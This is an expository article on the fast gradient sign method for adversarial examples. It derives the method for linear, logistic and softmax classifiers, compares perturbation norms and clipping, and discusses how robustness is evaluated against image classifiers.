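# The fast gradient sign method on linear, sigmoid and deep classifiers

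## Classifiers, input gradients and small perturbations

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters a machine-learning classifier's input very slightly to make the classifier err. It moves every input feature, such as each pixel of an image, up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the classifier's error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) to support an argument about why neural networks are so easy to fool. It belongs to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them, and researchers still use it as a quick first test of a new defence.

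### From pixels to a probability

A classifier takes a list of numbers, the features, and picks one of a fixed set of classes. In a greyscale image the features are the brightnesses of the pixels, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The simplest classifiers are linear: they multiply each feature by a weight, add up the products and add a constant, the bias. Writing x for the features, w for the weights and b for the bias, the result is the score, or logit:

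s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

With two classes, a positive score means one class and a negative score means the other. Inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary.

Take an image of three pixels, x = (0.8, 0.2, 0.5), and a classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and bias −1. The score is 1.6 − 0.2 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.65, so the classifier picks the positive class. To say how sure it is, it needs a probability, and the sigmoid function supplies one:

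σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

This S-shaped curve maps any score to a value between 0 and 1. Here σ(0.65) is 0.657, a probability of about 66%. The curve is almost flat for scores far from 0, so even a large change in the score barely changes the probability. A sigmoid in that state is called saturated.

A classifier with more than two classes computes one score per class, each with its own weights. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities that add up to one. Scores of 0.65, 0 and −1 become 0.583, 0.305 and 0.112. Without the third class, the first class gets 0.657, which equals the sigmoid of 0.65 because the sigmoid is the two-class softmax with one score held at zero.

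The cross-entropy loss measures how wrong the classifier is on an image whose true class is known. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the true class. If the true class in the three-pixel example is the positive one, the loss is −ln 0.657 = 0.42. A confident correct answer has a loss near zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability of the true class approaches zero.

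A neural network puts one or more hidden layers between the features and the scores. Each unit in a hidden layer computes its own weighted sum of the layer's inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function, such as the sigmoid or the rectifier (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The next layer takes these outputs as its features, and the last layer computes the scores as before. Without the nonlinear functions, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear classifier. A deep network is one with several hidden layers.

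### Two gradients of the same loss

The loss depends on the weights and on the input, and one can ask how it responds to either. A gradient is the list of answers: for each number that may vary, how fast the loss rises as that number goes up. The MIT lecture notes of Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, set the two uses next to each other. Writing θ for all the weights and biases, y for the true class and δ for a change to the input:

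- Training: choose θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y), with the images fixed.
- Attack: choose δ, from a set of permitted changes, to maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y), with θ fixed.

In the three-pixel example, the loss changes with the score at the rate σ(s) − 1 = −0.343. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights is −0.343 times x, which is (−0.27, −0.07, −0.17), and the gradient with respect to the input is −0.343 times w, which is (−0.69, 0.34, −0.17). A training step moves against the weight gradient, so it raises all three weights. An attacker follows the input gradient by darkening the first and third pixels and brightening the second. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing a network's gradients layer by layer from the output backwards, can compute both gradients. Anyone who has the weights can therefore get the input gradient with about as much computation as one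 training step on that image.

In a linear two-class model, the input gradient lies along w for every image, and only its length varies. With a hidden layer, its direction can also differ between images, even between an image and a slightly altered copy. An attacker who computes the gradient once and takes a single full step relies on a first-order approximation, which treats the loss near the image as linear, with the slope it has at the image.

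### Measuring a small change

An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and if the classifier then changed its label to "dog", the new label would be correct. A budget, usually written epsilon (ε), therefore caps the size of the change. Three measures of size are common. The max norm is the largest absolute change to any single feature. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The Euclidean norm, or ordinary distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Both of the following perturbations push the three-pixel image's score below zero.

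| Perturbation | Max norm | Euclidean norm | L1 norm | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, +0.2, −0.2) | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| (−0.4, 0, 0) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.15 |

A max-norm budget of 0.2 allows the first perturbation but not the second, while an L1 budget of 0.5 does the reverse. Calling a classifier robust is therefore meaningful only when the norm and the budget are specified, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) includes both in its definition of an adversarial example for this reason. The first perturbation is epsilon times the sign of the input gradient, the form that the fast gradient sign method always produces. For a linear two-class score, no other perturbation within the same max-norm budget moves the score further toward the wrong class.

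Experiments on this subject often use the same three image collections. MNIST consists of greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 features. CIFAR-10 consists of colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 features. ImageNet contains more than a million photographs, usually in a thousand classes. Classifiers commonly take these at 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 features, as do the networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026).

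A digital image usually stores 256 levels of brightness, so neighbouring levels lie 1/255 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues start from this fact and argue that a classifier has no good reason to respond to a change too small for the camera or file format to record. The standard limits on perturbation size are now a few such levels, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, both in the max norm.

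These budgets are a proxy for the real requirement, that the true class stay the same. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that real attackers seldom keep to a norm. Someone disguising a malicious program, for example, cares more about keeping it working than about making only a small change. Carlini and colleagues still defend the norms, arguing that a classifier that cannot withstand tiny, precisely defined changes will almost certainly not withstand looser, more realistic ones. A classifier that does withstand the tiny changes may still fail on the realistic ones.

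### Adversarial examples, and who can make them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Definitions vary slightly. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, count only images that the classifier got right before the change. This seems sensible, because otherwise ordinary mistakes would count as successful attacks. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims for a class the attacker chose in advance.

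Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the attacker has little or none and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's architecture but not its weights. The fast gradient sign method is a white-box attack because it needs the input gradient. An attacker without full knowledge of the target can still use it by training a substitute model, attacking the substitute, and trying the resulting inputs on the target. This often works and is called transfer.

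Carlini and colleagues defend the use of white-box attacks as a test, even though few real attackers have the model's weights. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. A defence that resists an attacker who knows everything also resists one who knows less.

### Robust accuracy and the worth of a cheap attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every perturbation within the budget. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because making no change is one of the permitted perturbations. The gap can be wide even in models built to resist attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model in its comparison has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% at a budget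 of 8/255. The best model not trained to resist attack has a clean accuracy of 99.5%.

The 75.28% figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy. There are too many possible perturbations to check them all, and as Doldo and colleagues explain, exact verification is in general computationally intractable. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that are still classified correctly. Suppose that a classifier gets 95 of 100 images right and that one gradient-sign step turns 40 of those into errors. Its robust accuracy is then at most 55%, because other perturbations of the same size might cause errors on any or all of the remaining 55 images.

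The fast gradient sign method is a useful baseline, a standard attack that takes little compute and that everyone can run first and compare with stronger ones. If it finds an adversarial example, anyone can check it and confirm that the classifier is not robust at that input. Failure to find one is only weak evidence of robustness, since a stronger attack may still succeed. Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, write that the method "was never intended to be a strong attack" and should never be the only one in an evaluation. They call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works.

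FGSM takes a single gradient step. The stronger alternative is usually an iterated attack, which takes many small steps and returns to the permitted region after each. The standard version, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes more computing time. Doldo and colleagues needed a median of only three steps per image against an undefended ImageNet network at a perturbation budget of 4/255, but some images on defended networks required thousands. The usual recommendation is to allow at least a thousand steps.

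A network's measured robustness depends on the attack used to test it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) gives results for a CIFAR-10 network with a recent defence. The network's accuracy is 86% on clean images, 60% under the gradient-sign step and 48% under the strongest attack in the comparison. Testing with the gradient-sign step alone would therefore have overstated its robust accuracy by at least twelve points.

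Larger errors have been common. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, re-tested published defences with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that counts a defence as failing on an image if any one of them succeeds. In all but one case they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than ten percentage points in 13 of 49 cases and more than thirty in eight. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, had already reduced the robust accuracy of several defences to almost zero by using attacks that need no gradient. Some of those defences had left the harmful perturbations in place and only stopped the gradient from pointing towards them, which is known as gradient masking.

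### The puzzle of 2013

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). It showed that deep networks, which had recently become the best image classifiers available, could give different answers for two photographs that no human can tell apart. This was surprising because the networks handled new photographs well. The researchers computed the perturbations with an optimisation procedure much slower than FGSM. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different data.

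Szegedy and colleagues described a network's output as "a highly nonlinear function of its input". To explain how an accurate network could make errors so close to its correct answers, they guessed that adversarial examples lie in tiny "pockets", too rare to turn up in a test set but spread so densely that there is one near almost every image. They compared them to the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line but are found in every interval of it. They did not know how often such inputs occur. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that speculative explanations had blamed the "extreme nonlinearity" of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting, in which a network learns accidental features of its training data.

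Some evidence already conflicted with the idea that adversarial examples lie in pockets created by a network's nonlinearity. Linear classifiers have no such pockets, yet the 2013 experiments had fooled linear softmax models too. The weakness also predates deep learning, as NIST traces adversarial examples for linear spam filters back to 2004. And if each network's errors came from its own particular nonlinearity, it is hard to see why adversarial examples should transfer between separately trained networks.

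Goodfellow and colleagues argued, contrary to the older explanation, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, in which many tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the score. The fast gradient sign method applies this idea by computing its perturbation as if the loss were linear in the input. If networks were as nonlinear as the older explanation supposed, the method should have failed on most of them.

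## Logistic regression on handwritten 3s and 7s

The linear explanation is easiest to test on a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues used logistic regression, which passes a linear score through a sigmoid, and trained it to distinguish the 3s in MNIST from the 7s. The model has one weight for each of the 784 pixels, plus a bias. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits and 99% of the digits altered by one gradient-sign step with a max-norm limit of 0.25.

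### Deriving the step

Let y be +1 for a 3 and −1 for a 7, and let s = w·x + b be the score. One formula then gives the cross-entropy loss for both digits:

loss = ln(1 + e^(−ys))

The loss is −ln σ(s) for a 3 and −ln(1 − σ(s)) for a 7. The product ys is positive when the model is right, and the loss falls as ys grows.

The chain rule gives the input gradient. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score is −y·σ(−ys), where σ(−ys) is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong digit. Call that probability q. Raising pixel i by a small amount changes the score by wᵢ times that amount, so

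input gradient = −y·q·w

In the earlier three-pixel example, y was +1 and q was 0.343. The value of q varies from image to image, but it is always positive, so it cannot change the sign of any entry.

For any differentiable classifier, Goodfellow and colleagues define the gradient-sign step as

δ = ε·sign(input gradient)

The sign function turns positive entries into +1 and negative entries into −1, and leaves zeros alone. For logistic regression the step becomes

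δ = −ε·y·sign(w)

The attack on a 3 darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative weight, each by ε. The attack on a 7 does the reverse.

With classes labeled y = −1 and y = 1, the sign of the gradient is −y·sign(w). Goodfellow and colleagues omit y and give −sign(w), which is correct only for the positive class, as Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) pointed out in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*. Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, label the classes 0 and 1 and arrive at ε·sign(0.5 − y)·sign(w), which is the same perturbation as −ε·y·sign(w) with labels −1 and 1.

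Taking the sign also stops the model's confidence from affecting the step size. An image on the decision boundary has q = 0.5, while one with a score of 3 in favour of the right digit has q = 0.047. A step proportional to the raw gradient would move the second image about a tenth as far as the first. The gradient-sign step moves both by the full budget. It fails only if the sigmoid saturates so far that the computer rounds q to zero.

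### Why no other perturbation does more

A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. If no entry of δ is larger than ε in absolute value, then

|w·δ| ≤ |w₁||δ₁| + … + |wₙ||δₙ| ≤ ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights. This is Hölder's inequality for the max norm and the L1 norm. The gradient-sign step reaches the limit: every product wᵢδᵢ equals −yε|wᵢ|, so all the terms push the same way and ys falls by exactly ε‖w‖₁. The image affects the loss only through ys, and the loss rises whenever ys falls. The perturbation that moves the score furthest toward the wrong digit therefore also produces the largest possible loss:

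worst-case loss = ln(1 + e^(−ys + ε‖w‖₁))

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang describe the bound as a classic result in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018). They state it for a classifier with a separate score for each of two classes, where w is the difference between the two weight vectors. Theoretical work on robust training still uses the worst-case loss, for example in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026).

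The fast gradient sign method finds the exact worst-case perturbation here, although its first-order estimate of the loss is approximate. In the three-pixel example with a budget of 0.2, the estimated rise in loss is 0.24, but the true rise is 0.30, from 0.42 to 0.72, because the loss curve gets steeper as the score moves toward the wrong class. This error doesn't affect the choice of perturbation. The loss always increases as the score moves toward the wrong class, so the worst direction at the starting point remains the worst throughout.

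The same algebra gives the distance from an image to the decision boundary. The step brings the score to zero when ε‖w‖₁ = |s|, so the smallest budget that can change the label is |s|/‖w‖₁. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) prove this geometrically in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*. The perturbations within a max-norm budget fill a cube centred on the image, and the cube grows with the budget. When the cube first meets the flat boundary, the points of contact include a corner, where every pixel has changed by the full budget. The signs of the weights determine which corner.

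If the gradient-sign step leaves this model's label unchanged, no other perturbation with max-norm at most ε can change it. The attack therefore gives the model's exact robust accuracy, whereas on a deep network it gives only an upper bound. Robust accuracy here is the fraction of test digits for which ys exceeds ε‖w‖₁, so it can be computed without building the altered images.

### Keeping the pixels between black and white

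Pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, and the full step can push them outside that range. The usual remedy is to clip them, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. It is not obvious that the clipped perturbation is still optimal, since another perturbation that keeps the pixels in range might increase the loss more.

For a linear score, clipping the gradient-sign step to the valid pixel range gives the most harmful perturbation allowed. Each pixel may change by at most ε and must stay between 0 and 1, so pixel i can fall by at most the smaller of ε and xᵢ, and rise by at most the smaller of ε and 1 − xᵢ. The score is a sum with a separate term for each pixel, and changing one pixel doesn't restrict the others. The attacker therefore does the most harm by moving every pixel as far as allowed in its harmful direction, which is what the clipped step does.

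Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, prove this as part of a slightly different problem, which is to find the smallest max-norm change that moves an image across the boundary while keeping its pixels between 0 and 1. Their algorithm raises the budget from zero and tracks which pixels have reached black or white and can contribute no more. It sorts the pixels by how far each can change before reaching its limit, then finds the answer in a single pass. Sometimes no answer exists, because even the most harmful image within the range keeps its label.

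### The Euclidean version

Under a Euclidean budget the pixels share one allowance, and it pays to spend more of it where the weights are large. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |w·δ| ≤ ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean norm of w. The perturbation that reaches this limit lies along w itself:

δ = −ε·y·w/‖w‖₂

Setting the shift ε‖w‖₂ equal to |s| gives the distance to the boundary, |w·x + b|/‖w‖₂, which is the standard distance from a point to a plane. *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) derives the worst perturbation for the logistic loss under every norm at once, and Zhao gives the matching formula for the distance. For each norm, the distance is the absolute score divided by the dual norm of the weights, which is the largest shift in the score that a perturbation of size one can cause. The following table applies this rule to the three-pixel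 classifier, with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and a score of 0.65.

| Norm of the budget | Most harmful perturbation | Largest shift in the score | Distance to the boundary in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm | Every pixel by ε, with signs set by w | ε times the L1 norm of w | 0.19 |
| Euclidean norm | Each pixel in proportion to its weight | ε times the Euclidean norm of w | 0.28 |
| L1 norm | Only the pixel with the largest weight | ε times the largest absolute weight | 0.33 |

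Clipping is more complicated under a Euclidean budget than under the max norm, which limits each pixel separately. When a pixel reaches black or white early, part of the shared Euclidean budget is left unused and can go toward changing other pixels. Hein and Andriushchenko show that the best perturbation is still a clipped multiple of w, but with a larger multiplier than it would have without clipping. Simply clipping the ordinary Euclidean step therefore falls short of the optimum.

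### 784 small pushes

Suppose every weight in a 784-pixel classifier is either +0.05 or −0.05. The L1 norm of the weights is then 784 × 0.05 = 39.2. A gradient-sign step that changes each pixel by 0.25 shifts the score by only 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 per pixel, but by 0.25 × 39.2 = 9.8 in total.

Random noise that adds or subtracts 0.25 at each pixel with equal probability looks just as large as the gradient-sign step. Each pixel still contributes 0.0125 to the score in magnitude, but about half of the contributions are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel. Their sum has mean zero and standard deviation √784 × 0.0125 = 28 × 0.0125 = 0.35. The gradient-sign step therefore moves the score 28 times as far as a typical draw of random noise, a factor equal to the square root of the number of pixels.

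The sigmoid turns these shifts into probabilities. The table gives the probability of the correct digit for four images with different starting scores, where "noise" means a shift of one standard deviation toward the wrong digit.

| Starting score | Unaltered | After noise (−0.35) | After the gradient-sign step (−9.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 65.7% | 0.015% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 97.5% | 0.30% |
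| 8 | 99.97% | 99.95% | 14.2% |
| 12 | 99.9994% | 99.9991% | 90.0% |

For an image with a score of 4, the fast gradient sign step moves the classifier from near certainty in the right answer to near certainty in the wrong one. Random noise would have to change the score by more than eleven standard deviations to flip the same image, and the chance of that is below one in 10²⁸ by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms. Only images with a score above 9.8, or a probability above 99.99%, are still classified correctly after the step.

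The shift of 9.8 matters only relative to the scores. Doubling all the weights and the bias would double both the shift, to 19.6, and every score, so the decision boundary would stay where it was and only the stated confidence would change. The image with a score of 4 lies 4/39.2 = 0.10 from the boundary in the max norm under either set of weights.

Clipping weakens the attack on a pure black-and-white image because black pixels cannot darken and white pixels cannot brighten. If the attack would brighten half the pixels of each shade and darken the other half, only half the pixels can change, and the shift in the score drops to 4.9. That is still enough to change the classification of the image with a score of 4, but not the one with a score of 8.

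Goodfellow and colleagues write the general shift in the score as εmn, where ε is the maximum change to each pixel, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of features. As images get larger, ε stays fixed but the shift grows in proportion to n, provided that m does not shrink. Later critics have questioned that assumption. Goodfellow and colleagues also observe that zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any weight vector, so in many cases it has almost no effect on the score.

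For coin-toss noise, the ratio of the attack's shift to the noise's shift is the L1 norm of the weights divided by their Euclidean norm. This ratio equals √n when the weights are all equal in size and is smaller otherwise. Franceschi and colleagues prove that the same ratio holds, up to a constant factor, for noise drawn uniformly from the whole max-norm cube. If the weight vector points in a random direction, the ratio is close to 0.8√n, or about 22 for an MNIST image. If only one weight is nonzero, the ratio is 1 and the attack has no advantage over noise, because only one pixel affects the classifier's score.

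They tested the theory on a linear MNIST classifier that separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 with 84% accuracy. For each of 1,000 test images, they searched for the smallest amount of noise that changed the label in 1.5% of draws. A formula with one fitted constant closely predicted the results in every norm they tried. For the max norm and 784 pixels, it implies that the noise must be about 11 times as large as the worst-case perturbation. This is below 28, the square root of 784, partly because only 1.5% of draws need to change the label and partly because trained weights are uneven. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had earlier found that, in an artificial task with 2,500 features, a linear classifier tolerated random noise at least 15 times as large as the adversarial perturbation it could withstand.

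### One pattern for every digit

The perturbation −ε·y·sign(w) depends on the label but not on the image. An attacker can compute sign(w) once, then subtract ε·sign(w) from every 3 and add it to every 7. Haldar and Song therefore describe the attack as a piecewise constant function, with one value for each class. Clipping makes the perturbation depend on the image, but only by reducing the change at pixels that are already near black or white.

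The attacker needs to know each image's label, because adding the same pattern to every image pushes all the scores the same way. The model then misclassifies 7s as 3s and becomes more confident that the 3s are 3s. With equal numbers of the two digits, the error rate would be close to a half. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude more broadly from the shared pattern that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it starts from. This contradicts the idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets, at least for linear models.

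Goodfellow and colleagues remark that a person would not readily connect the pattern with the difference between a 3 and a 7, even though the model fits the data well. Galloway and colleagues attribute part of this to the sign function. Pixels around the edge of an MNIST image are almost always black, and their weights are close to zero but seldom exactly zero. If a pixel is black in every training image, the gradient for its weight is zero, so training without a weight penalty leaves the weight at its random starting value. The sign function turns these meaningless weights into changes as large as those to any other pixel, which appear as a noisy border a few pixels wide.

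Changing the border pixels adds visible distortion but hardly affects the score. Galloway and colleagues measured this unnecessary distortion on their own logistic model. They multiplied the normalised gradient by 100 and clipped the result at ±0.25, so that pixels with substantial weights changed by the full 0.25 and those with tiny weights barely changed. This attack caused 58.9% errors, compared with 59.1% for the gradient-sign step, and reduced the average Euclidean distortion from 4.57% to 4.00%. The gradient-sign step is the strongest attack within a max-norm limit, but it changes pixels by the full amount even when they barely affect the score.

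The error rate of about 59% is also far below the original model's 99%, although the task, the type of model and the budget were the same. Galloway and colleagues had started the weights at the average 3 minus the average 7 and trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Their model misclassified 4% of clean digits, compared with 1.6% for the original. The two error rates under attack are comparable because the step is exact on both models. About 41% of the test digits keep their correct label under every permitted perturbation with the second model, compared with 1% with the first. Two linear models can therefore classify clean digits almost equally well while their boundaries lie at very different distances from those digits.

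### Why a budget of 0.25

A change of 0.25 is easy to see, at about 64 of the 256 brightness levels in a digital image, or eight times the usual 8/255 budget on CIFAR-10. The argument that a classifier should ignore changes too small for a camera to record justifies a budget of about one level. A change of that size would hardly affect the 784-pixel classifier above. It would shift the score by 0.15, lowering the predicted probability for an image with a score of 4 from 98.2% to 97.9%.

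Goodfellow and colleagues therefore defend 0.25 on other grounds. MNIST images contain some grey, but they are essentially binary, with each pixel recording ink or no ink. In their view, a classifier should cope with any perturbation in a range of width 0.5, or 0.25 up or down, and they note that people read the altered digits without difficulty. They no longer require the perturbation to be invisible, only to leave the digit the same. Galloway and colleagues dispute that even this weaker requirement is met for their own model, because they consider its altered digits ambiguous to human readers.

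The argument about ink is sound for a purely black-and-white digit. A black pixel raised to 0.25 is still closer to black, and a white pixel lowered to 0.75 is still closer to white, so rounding every pixel to the nearer of 0 and 1 would restore the original image exactly. Logistic regression cannot do this rounding because its score is a weighted sum of the raw pixel values, so changing a pixel by 0.25 always changes the score by a quarter of that pixel's weight.

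## Softmax regression with ten and a thousand classes

Logistic regression has a single decision boundary, so an attacker has only one direction to consider. Softmax regression extends it to more than two classes by giving each class its own linear score, which creates a boundary between the true class and each other class. A digit classifier can mistake a 4 for any of nine other digits, and the perturbation that best turns a 4 into a 9 may move it away from a 7. The gradient-sign step uses one direction for all nine, which may not be the best direction for any of them.

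### The gradient mixes the rivals

Write s_k = w_k·x + b_k for the score of class k, p_k for its softmax probability and y for the true class. The cross-entropy loss depends only on how far each score lies above or below the true one:

loss = −ln p_y = ln(e^(s₁ − s_y) + e^(s₂ − s_y) + … )

The sum runs over all the classes, and the true class contributes e⁰ = 1. Each difference s_j − s_y changes with the input at the rate w_j − w_y, and the chain rule weights that rate by p_j. This gives

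input gradient = sum over the rivals j of p_j(w_j − w_y)

If there is only one incorrect class j, the gradient always has the same signs as w_j − w_y and the step is exact, as in logistic regression. When there are several incorrect classes, the gradient is a weighted sum of these differences, and its signs may not match those of any one of them.

Take a classifier with two features and three classes. The true class has weights (0, 0) and bias 1. Rival 1 has weights (3, −2), rival 2 has weights (−2, 3), and both have bias 0. At the input (0, 0) the scores are 1, 0 and 0, so the classifier is right, with a probability of 57.6%. Each rival has 21.2%. The input gradient is

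0.212 × (3, −2) + 0.212 × (−2, 3) = (0.212, 0.212)

With a max-norm budget of 0.5, the gradient-sign step moves the input to (0.5, 0.5). Each rival's score gains 1.5 from one feature and loses 1 from the other, so both end at 0.5, still below the true class's score. The perturbation (0.5, −0.5) instead lowers rival 2's score but raises rival 1's through both features, to 2.5, which exceeds the true class's score.

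| Perturbation | True score | Rival 1 | Rival 2 | Probability of true class | Loss | First-order estimate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 57.6% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 45.2% | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 1 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 18.1% | 1.71 | 0.55 |

A perturbation of size just over 0.2 is enough to change this classifier's prediction, but the gradient-sign step changes it only when the step size is more than 1, five times as large.

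### Attacking one rival at a time

The exact attack treats each rival class as a separate two-class problem. By the two-class proof, the best perturbation against rival j is ε·sign(w_j − w_y), which raises j's score relative to that of the true class y by ε times the L1 norm of w_j − w_y. The attacker computes one such perturbation per rival and keeps the one that puts its rival furthest ahead. Raghunathan and colleagues likewise define the optimal attack as the one that gives some wrong class the largest possible lead over the true class. The attack remains exact after clipping to the valid pixel range, for the same reason as with two classes.

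If none of these perturbations changes the label, no perturbation within the budget can. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) certifies the label as safe if, for every rival class, the gap between the two scores exceeds ε times the L1 norm of the difference in weights. A linear classifier's exact robust accuracy is the share of test images that are correctly classified and pass this check, which takes nine comparisons per image for digits and 999 for ImageNet. The distance to the nearest boundary is the smallest ratio of gap to norm among the rivals. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies this rule repeatedly to deep networks.

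The 2014 paper correctly claimed that the fast gradient sign method is exact for logistic regression with two classes. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) states that the method finds the most damaging perturbation in the max norm for multi-class logistic regression, another name for softmax regression. The three-class example is a counterexample to this.

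Taking many small steps instead of one does not solve the problem. If an iterated attack starts at (0, 0) in the example, the two entries of the gradient stay equal at every step, so the attack ends at (0.5, 0.5), where the single step landed. A random starting point usually helps. If the two features of the starting point differ by more than about 0.08, one rival is far enough ahead of the other to dominate the gradient, and the attack succeeds. This happens for about 84% of starting points in the permitted square.

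In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) measured the same failure on random linear classifiers. They used one feature and three classes, drew the weights and biases uniformly between −1 and 1, and repeated the experiment a million times. Where an error was possible, an ordinary iterated attack with two random starts found one in 96.16% of cases. The rate fell to 92.39% when only one of the two wrong classes could score highest, and it fell further as they added classes that could not. A good classifier probably has few wrong classes that could score highest near any given image. They prove that attacking each wrong class in turn always finds the best perturbation of a linear model, and this attack succeeded every time in their experiment.

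### How wrong the first-order estimate can be

The softmax loss is convex in the input, which means that along any straight line of inputs its graph never bends downward. (The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex in the scores, and the scores are linear in the input.) A convex function never falls below its tangent, so

loss after the step ≥ loss before + ε × (L1 norm of the input gradient)

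The right-hand side is the first-order estimate, so the true loss after the step is always at least as large as this estimate. In the example, the estimate for the gradient-sign step was 0.76 and the true loss was 0.79.

The estimate is still unreliable for finding the worst perturbation, because it understates the effect of some far more than others. It predicts no change in the loss for (0.5, −0.5), which triples it. As the input moves in that direction, rival 1 gains probability and rival 2 loses it, so the gradient turns toward rival 1. The estimate doesn't account for this turn because it uses only the slope at the starting point.

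Because the loss is convex, it is also largest at a corner of the permitted cube, where every feature has changed by the full budget. But a cube in 784 dimensions has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, too many to check. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) derives an exact formula for the worst case of the multi-class hinge loss. This loss depends only on the highest-scoring rival class, so its worst case can be found by considering one rival at a time. For softmax cross-entropy, the paper derives only an upper bound, by adding ε times the L1 norm of w_j − w_y to every rival's score at once.

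In the three-class example, the bound is 2.30, but the largest loss that any permitted perturbation can reach is 1.71. The bound is too high because it assumes that each of the two rival classes can receive the perturbation that favors it most at the same time. Goodfellow and colleagues observe, in a discussion of weight penalties, that one perturbation usually cannot align with the weights of every class.

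An attacker who maximises the cross-entropy exactly might still miss a perturbation that causes an error. For example, with the true class's bias changed to 3, the rivals' weights changed to (3, −0.1) and (−0.1, 3), and a budget of 1, the perturbation (1, 1) gives the highest possible loss, 1.03. It brings both rivals' scores to only 2.9, so the label stays correct. The perturbation (1, −1) brings rival 1's score to 3.1 and changes the label, but its loss is only 0.75 because the true class keeps a probability of 47.5%. This cannot happen with two classes, since a higher loss always means a smaller lead for the true class.

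### Ten digits

Goodfellow and colleagues applied the gradient-sign step to a softmax classifier for all ten MNIST digits, with the same budget of 0.25 that they used on the 3s and 7s. The classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered test images, with an average confidence of 79.3%. The step is inexact for this classifier, but the exact attack could have raised the error rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

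One reason is that a budget of 0.25 over 784 pixels is so large that an imperfect direction is good enough. Another is that the differences w_j − w_y all contain the same term, −w_y. Lowering the true class's score raises every other class relative to it, so the best perturbations for reaching each of them are largely similar.

A rough estimate of this second effect assumes that the weights of every class are independent draws from the same normal distribution. Any two of the differences then have a correlation of one half. If all nine rivals are equally probable, the gradient-sign step closes the gap to each of them by about 75% as much as a perturbation aimed at that rival alone. With 999 equally probable rivals, the figure is 71%. Unequal probabilities help the attacker because the most likely rival then has a larger share of the gradient. These percentages are only a guide, since trained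 weights are not independent. The three-class example, where the step achieved only 20% of the possible shift, seems unusual because its true class has zero weights, so the differences have no common part, and the rivals' weights point in nearly opposite directions.

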